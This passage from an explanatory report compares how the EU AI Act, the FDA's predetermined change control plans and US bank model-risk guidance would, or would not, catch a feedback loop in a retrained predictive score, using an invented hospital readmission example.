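The AI Act's main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment, hiring and law enforcement. Others are part of products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is a deployer.

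Article 15(4), in the European Commission's *Article 15*, contains a specific rule on feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Providers must design these systems so that "possibly biased outputs" affect their later input data as little as possible, and must take appropriate measures against any loops that remain.

This may not cover the readmission score. A company that retrains its model in-house and releases a fixed version each quarter could argue that the system does not continue to learn after sale, even though the feedback loop is the same. The word "biased" is also a problem. If doctors act on a correct score and prevent a readmission, the score was not biased in the ordinary sense, but the next version may still underestimate the risk.

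The article doesn't prescribe a hold-out set or any other way to detect a feedback loop. Technical standards could supply that detail, but they are late.

### Six months of logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, where the logs must include the times of use and the people who checked the result. For other systems, providers must work out which events are relevant.

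Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. The period must suit the system's purpose, so it may need to be longer, and other laws can change it.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short to detect many feedback loops. Scotland's SPARRA score predicts admissions over the next 12 months, so a health service that kept its logs only for the minimum period would delete a score before knowing whether it was right. The invented hospital would need more than a year of logs to find its error from the total of its quarterly gaps. The automatic log may also lack outcomes, because hospitals usually record these later in a different system.

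*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and model versions do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from how people delegate to a system or oversee it. For example, a log of scores would not show whether a doctor had simply deferred to a score.

### Monitoring after sale

The European Commission's *Article 72* could fill some of these gaps. It requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The data can come from deployers or other sources. Deployers must also monitor the system and report risks. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it. The Act's introductory text, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes providers' monitoring as key to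 dealing with systems that continue to learn.

In the readmission example, a plan would find the error if it included tracing a sample of patients to other hospitals, but not if it only compared the score with the first hospital's records every quarter. Both plans might look reasonable. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template, which could favour one of them.

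### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved several of these dates. It took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Provisions | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12, 15, 19 and 26, for uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
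| Article 72 | 2 August 2026 | No change |

Article 72 therefore already applies, but it probably has little practical effect for now, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet, and neither do the requirements that providers' monitoring is supposed to check.

Systems already on the market when the new dates arrive do not have to comply unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If ordinary retraining does not count as a design change, a private lender could keep retraining a score it introduced in 2027 without ever having to follow the rule on feedback loops.

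The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where to limit the Act's requirements for products covered by other laws that give at least equal protection. It can limit Article 15, so the feedback rule may not apply in full to every medical device.

### Who assesses a high-risk system

Providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, including those for credit, hiring and most police uses. For biometric systems, the European Commission's *Article 43* allows self-assessment only if the provider has fully applied recognised standards. Otherwise a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a national authority, must do the assessment. Medical devices follow the procedure in their own law, which often involves a notified body too. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the choice of procedure also affects the requirements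 the assessing body must meet.

A provider's own assessment is largely a check against documents. As set out in DATUREX's *Annex VI*, the provider verifies its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that the design process and monitoring match that documentation. If the documentation describes a quarterly comparison with the hospital's records, the assessment can confirm that the company makes the comparison, but it may not reveal errors in the records.

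A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified in the first assessment do not count as substantial. The provider therefore does not have to repeat the assessment every quarter, but an error can grow even if the provider makes only the changes it specified.

### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement called the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer asks the agency to approve certain future changes along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, provided the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The plan must include performance requirements for the changes, and labelling or notification requirements to inform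 users of them.

*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the FDA's current advice, which is not binding. Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) describes the three parts of a plan. For the readmission score, these parts might contain the following.

| Part of the plan | What the maker might write |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain every quarter, with the same inputs and the same intended use |
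| Protocol for making them | Which records to use, how to retrain, which tests the new version must pass, and how hospitals will receive it |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and how the company will limit the risks |

The FDA's reviewers can look for a feedback loop before they approve the plan. They could ask where the readmission records come from, or require the company to test each version on patients whose doctors did not see a score. Without such checks, each new version of the invented score could pass its tests, because the gap never exceeds 0.6 points in any quarter. The choice of test data is therefore especially important when the FDA approves new versions in advance.

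Monitoring might not catch the error either. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes monitoring plans to detect changes in a model's performance and look for causes such as shifts in its input data. In the example, the inputs have not shifted because the patients are the same as before, and only the records of their outcomes have become less reliable.

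The FDA recognises that a device's performance can change after sale. It is a different problem when the device itself alters an outcome, and checks of predictive performance can miss this, as in the radiotherapy example. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, new frameworks for evaluating performance in real use are still to come.

Some scores may avoid this process because the FDA has relaxed its oversight of tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can review for themselves. Clinicians' review is a reasonable safeguard against an odd result for one patient but a weak one against feedback, because a doctor who sees a score of 17 per cent cannot tell from it that the right figure is 21.

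### Effective challenge in banks

For 15 years, US banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and another regulator issued in 2011. It advised them to review each model at least once a year and to have it validated, generally by people who neither built nor used it. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand a model, have no stake in its approval and can get it changed.

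The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The three main federal bank regulators issued it together and also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and says challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. Staff who had doubts about the GPT-4o update had expertise but not enough influence to stop it.

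To validate a model, reviewers examine whether its design, assumptions and data make sense, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and monitor whether it still works as products, clients and markets change. They normally do this before the bank first uses the model, and how often they repeat it depends on the model. The new guidance also advises banks to validate models they buy from vendors, even when the vendor withholds the code or data.

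In the bank version of the example, the score would pass a routine comparison with recorded outcomes every quarter. A good challenger might notice that the gap between the score and the outcomes was always in the same direction. If the score were equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of eight gaps in the same direction would be less than 1 per cent. The challenger could then ask how staff recorded missed payments. Effective challenge is supposed to produce questions like this, but the guidance can't ensure that anyone asks them.

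The new guidance is also easier to ignore. It is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that supervisors will still act when a bank manages its models so poorly that it leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance does not cover generative AI, though the regulators plan to ask for information about it.

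The guidance defines model risk as the possibility of adverse financial consequences, which makes some of the harm from selective labels hard to see. When a bank's score wrongly rejects a good borrower, the bank loses possible profit, but no loan goes bad and the accounts show no loss. Comparing the score with recorded outcomes will not reveal these mistaken rejections, but a validator can investigate them, as Valdrighi and colleagues did with their limits on unseen repayment.

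### The three regimes side by side

The table assumes that the AI Act's postponed rules are in force and that the score comes under each regime.

| | AI Act | US device plan | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the organisation record? | Events in automatic logs, and performance data under its own monitoring plan | Planned changes, the protocol for making them, and their likely impact | Nothing strictly, but the guidance recommends a model inventory and adequate documentation |
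| Who looks? | The provider and deployer, and for many medical devices a notified body | The FDA before approval, then mainly the maker | The bank's validators, sometimes its internal auditors, and supervisors |
| Would a quarterly comparison with the records find the growing error? | No | No | No |
| What would find it? | A monitoring plan that uses outside records | An approved protocol that requires outside records | A challenger who questions the records |

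All three allow an organisation to do the check that works, but none clearly requires it. The AI Act comes closest, because it makes feedback loops a legal concern for some systems. The bank guidance best describes the person who might find one. A rule combining the two would require an organisation to look for feedback and to have a reviewer with the skill and authority to act on any that was found.

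### Whether reviews find the problem

There is little direct evidence that reviews under any of these regimes catch feedback loops. Most research so far is about whether companies use the procedures at all. Dabek and colleagues looked at AI-enabled devices between 2023 and 2025 and found that most manufacturers did not use change control plans, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. They called this a missed opportunity to improve devices, but we can't tell from low use how well the plans work.

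Companies may not be ready for the AI Act's logging rules either. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that most medium-sized companies have policies for keeping data but often cannot prove that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. Some offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight when they should be able to name a reviewer and say when that person must step in. The piece was written before the dates moved and is based on a practitioner's judgement rather than a survey.

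The cases covered earlier suggest that both internal and external reviews can find problems. Staff found the ones at Vanderbilt and Cursor, and outside academics measured the racial gap in tax audits. In each case the reviewers had detailed records. But somebody found the problem in all of these cases, so they can't show how often reviewers miss one.

A regulator could test how well reviewers detect errors by giving them logs from simulated models, some with a planted error like the missing readmissions. It could then count how many flawed models they found and how many sound ones they wrongly flagged. The results would also show whether a given reviewer does better with more data or more time.

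### Cost and privacy

Critics usually complain that such rules cost too much, and European lawmakers have partly agreed. The 2026 amendments describe the compliance burden as heavier than expected, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. They let smaller companies use a simplified form for technical documentation.

Staff time will probably cost more than storage. If the hospital scored 100,000 patients a quarter and each entry took 1,000 characters, a year of logs would fill about 400 megabytes. If tracing a patient to other hospitals took 20 minutes, a sample of 1,000 would take about 330 hours. A sample of 200 would take about 67 hours and would be expected to reveal nine or ten missing readmissions by the eighth quarter. A small hospital could therefore look for large errors at a modest cost, though it would find small ones later.

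Privacy is a harder objection, because the most useful log is also the most intrusive. Finding the missing readmissions requires linking a patient's records across hospitals. Checking whether the error affects one ethnic group more than another requires data on ethnicity, which many organisations avoid collecting.

Article 4a, which the 2026 amendments added, allows more organisations to use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias when they can't do so any other way. For the newly covered organisations, it specifically mentions cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which describes a feedback loop. It requires safeguards such as pseudonyms and strict limits on access, but doesn't oblige these organisations to look for bias.

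They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. This protects patients, but it suits a one-time correction better than a feedback loop that can bring the bias back. If the bias returned after three more retrainings, the hospital would have to collect the sensitive data again and could not compare them with the original set. Keeping summary figures for each group and model version would preserve some of the evidence without keeping any patient's records.

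### Access for outsiders

Companies often object that outside review would expose trade secrets, and police forces often object that it would expose their operations. The AI Act largely accommodates the police, since its monitoring duties do not cover sensitive operational data from law enforcement bodies. Those data could include where officers patrolled and how they discovered each crime, which a reviewer needs to know to detect the feedback loop in predictive policing.

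A reviewer can test a model without the company's code or the model's weights by comparing its predictions with independently measured outcomes. A bank can test a vendor's score this way. Under the amended Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documentation through the authority that supervises the system, if they need it for their work.

The Commission's AI Office has stronger powers over AI on the largest online platforms and many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. It can inspect premises, appoint independent experts and order a company to keep data and documents. An order to preserve logs could matter a great deal for a slow feedback loop if it arrives before the company deletes them. These powers are for enforcing the Act, so Article 15(4) still covers video recommenders and chatbots only if they count as high-risk.

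### Reviewers paid by the reviewed

A reviewer who depends on a company for work has a reason not to upset it. The regimes offer different degrees of independence.

| Reviewer | Who chooses the reviewer? | Who pays? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker itself | The maker | The maker | Credit scores under the AI Act |
| Other staff in the same organisation | The organisation | The organisation | Validators in a US bank |
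| An outside body | The maker | The maker | Many medical devices in Europe |
| An outside body acting for the Commission | The Commission | The maker | Some biometric systems under the AI Office |
| A public agency | The law | Taxpayers and industry fees | The FDA |

When a notified body assesses a system, the provider can usually choose which one, so a strict body might lose business to a lenient one. Under the Act, a public supervisory authority must instead assess biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities. For the systems in the fourth row, the 2026 amendments have the Commission choose the notified body, although the company still pays. The Commission can withdraw the work if the body does it badly.

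Banks' validators are employees, which seems to make them less independent than a notified body. The revised guidance says that incentives can conflict, but that good validation depends more on the rigour of the review than on the reviewers' position in the organisation. This view has some merit, because an employee can see the raw data every day and may know that staff have started to record missed payments differently, whereas an outsider might visit once a year and read what the bank provides.

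The best arrangement may be for employees to do the routine work while an outside reviewer chooses a random sample of cases and traces their outcomes independently. An outside reviewer who received only the first hospital's records would see the same 0.4-point gap as the company, regardless of who paid for the review.
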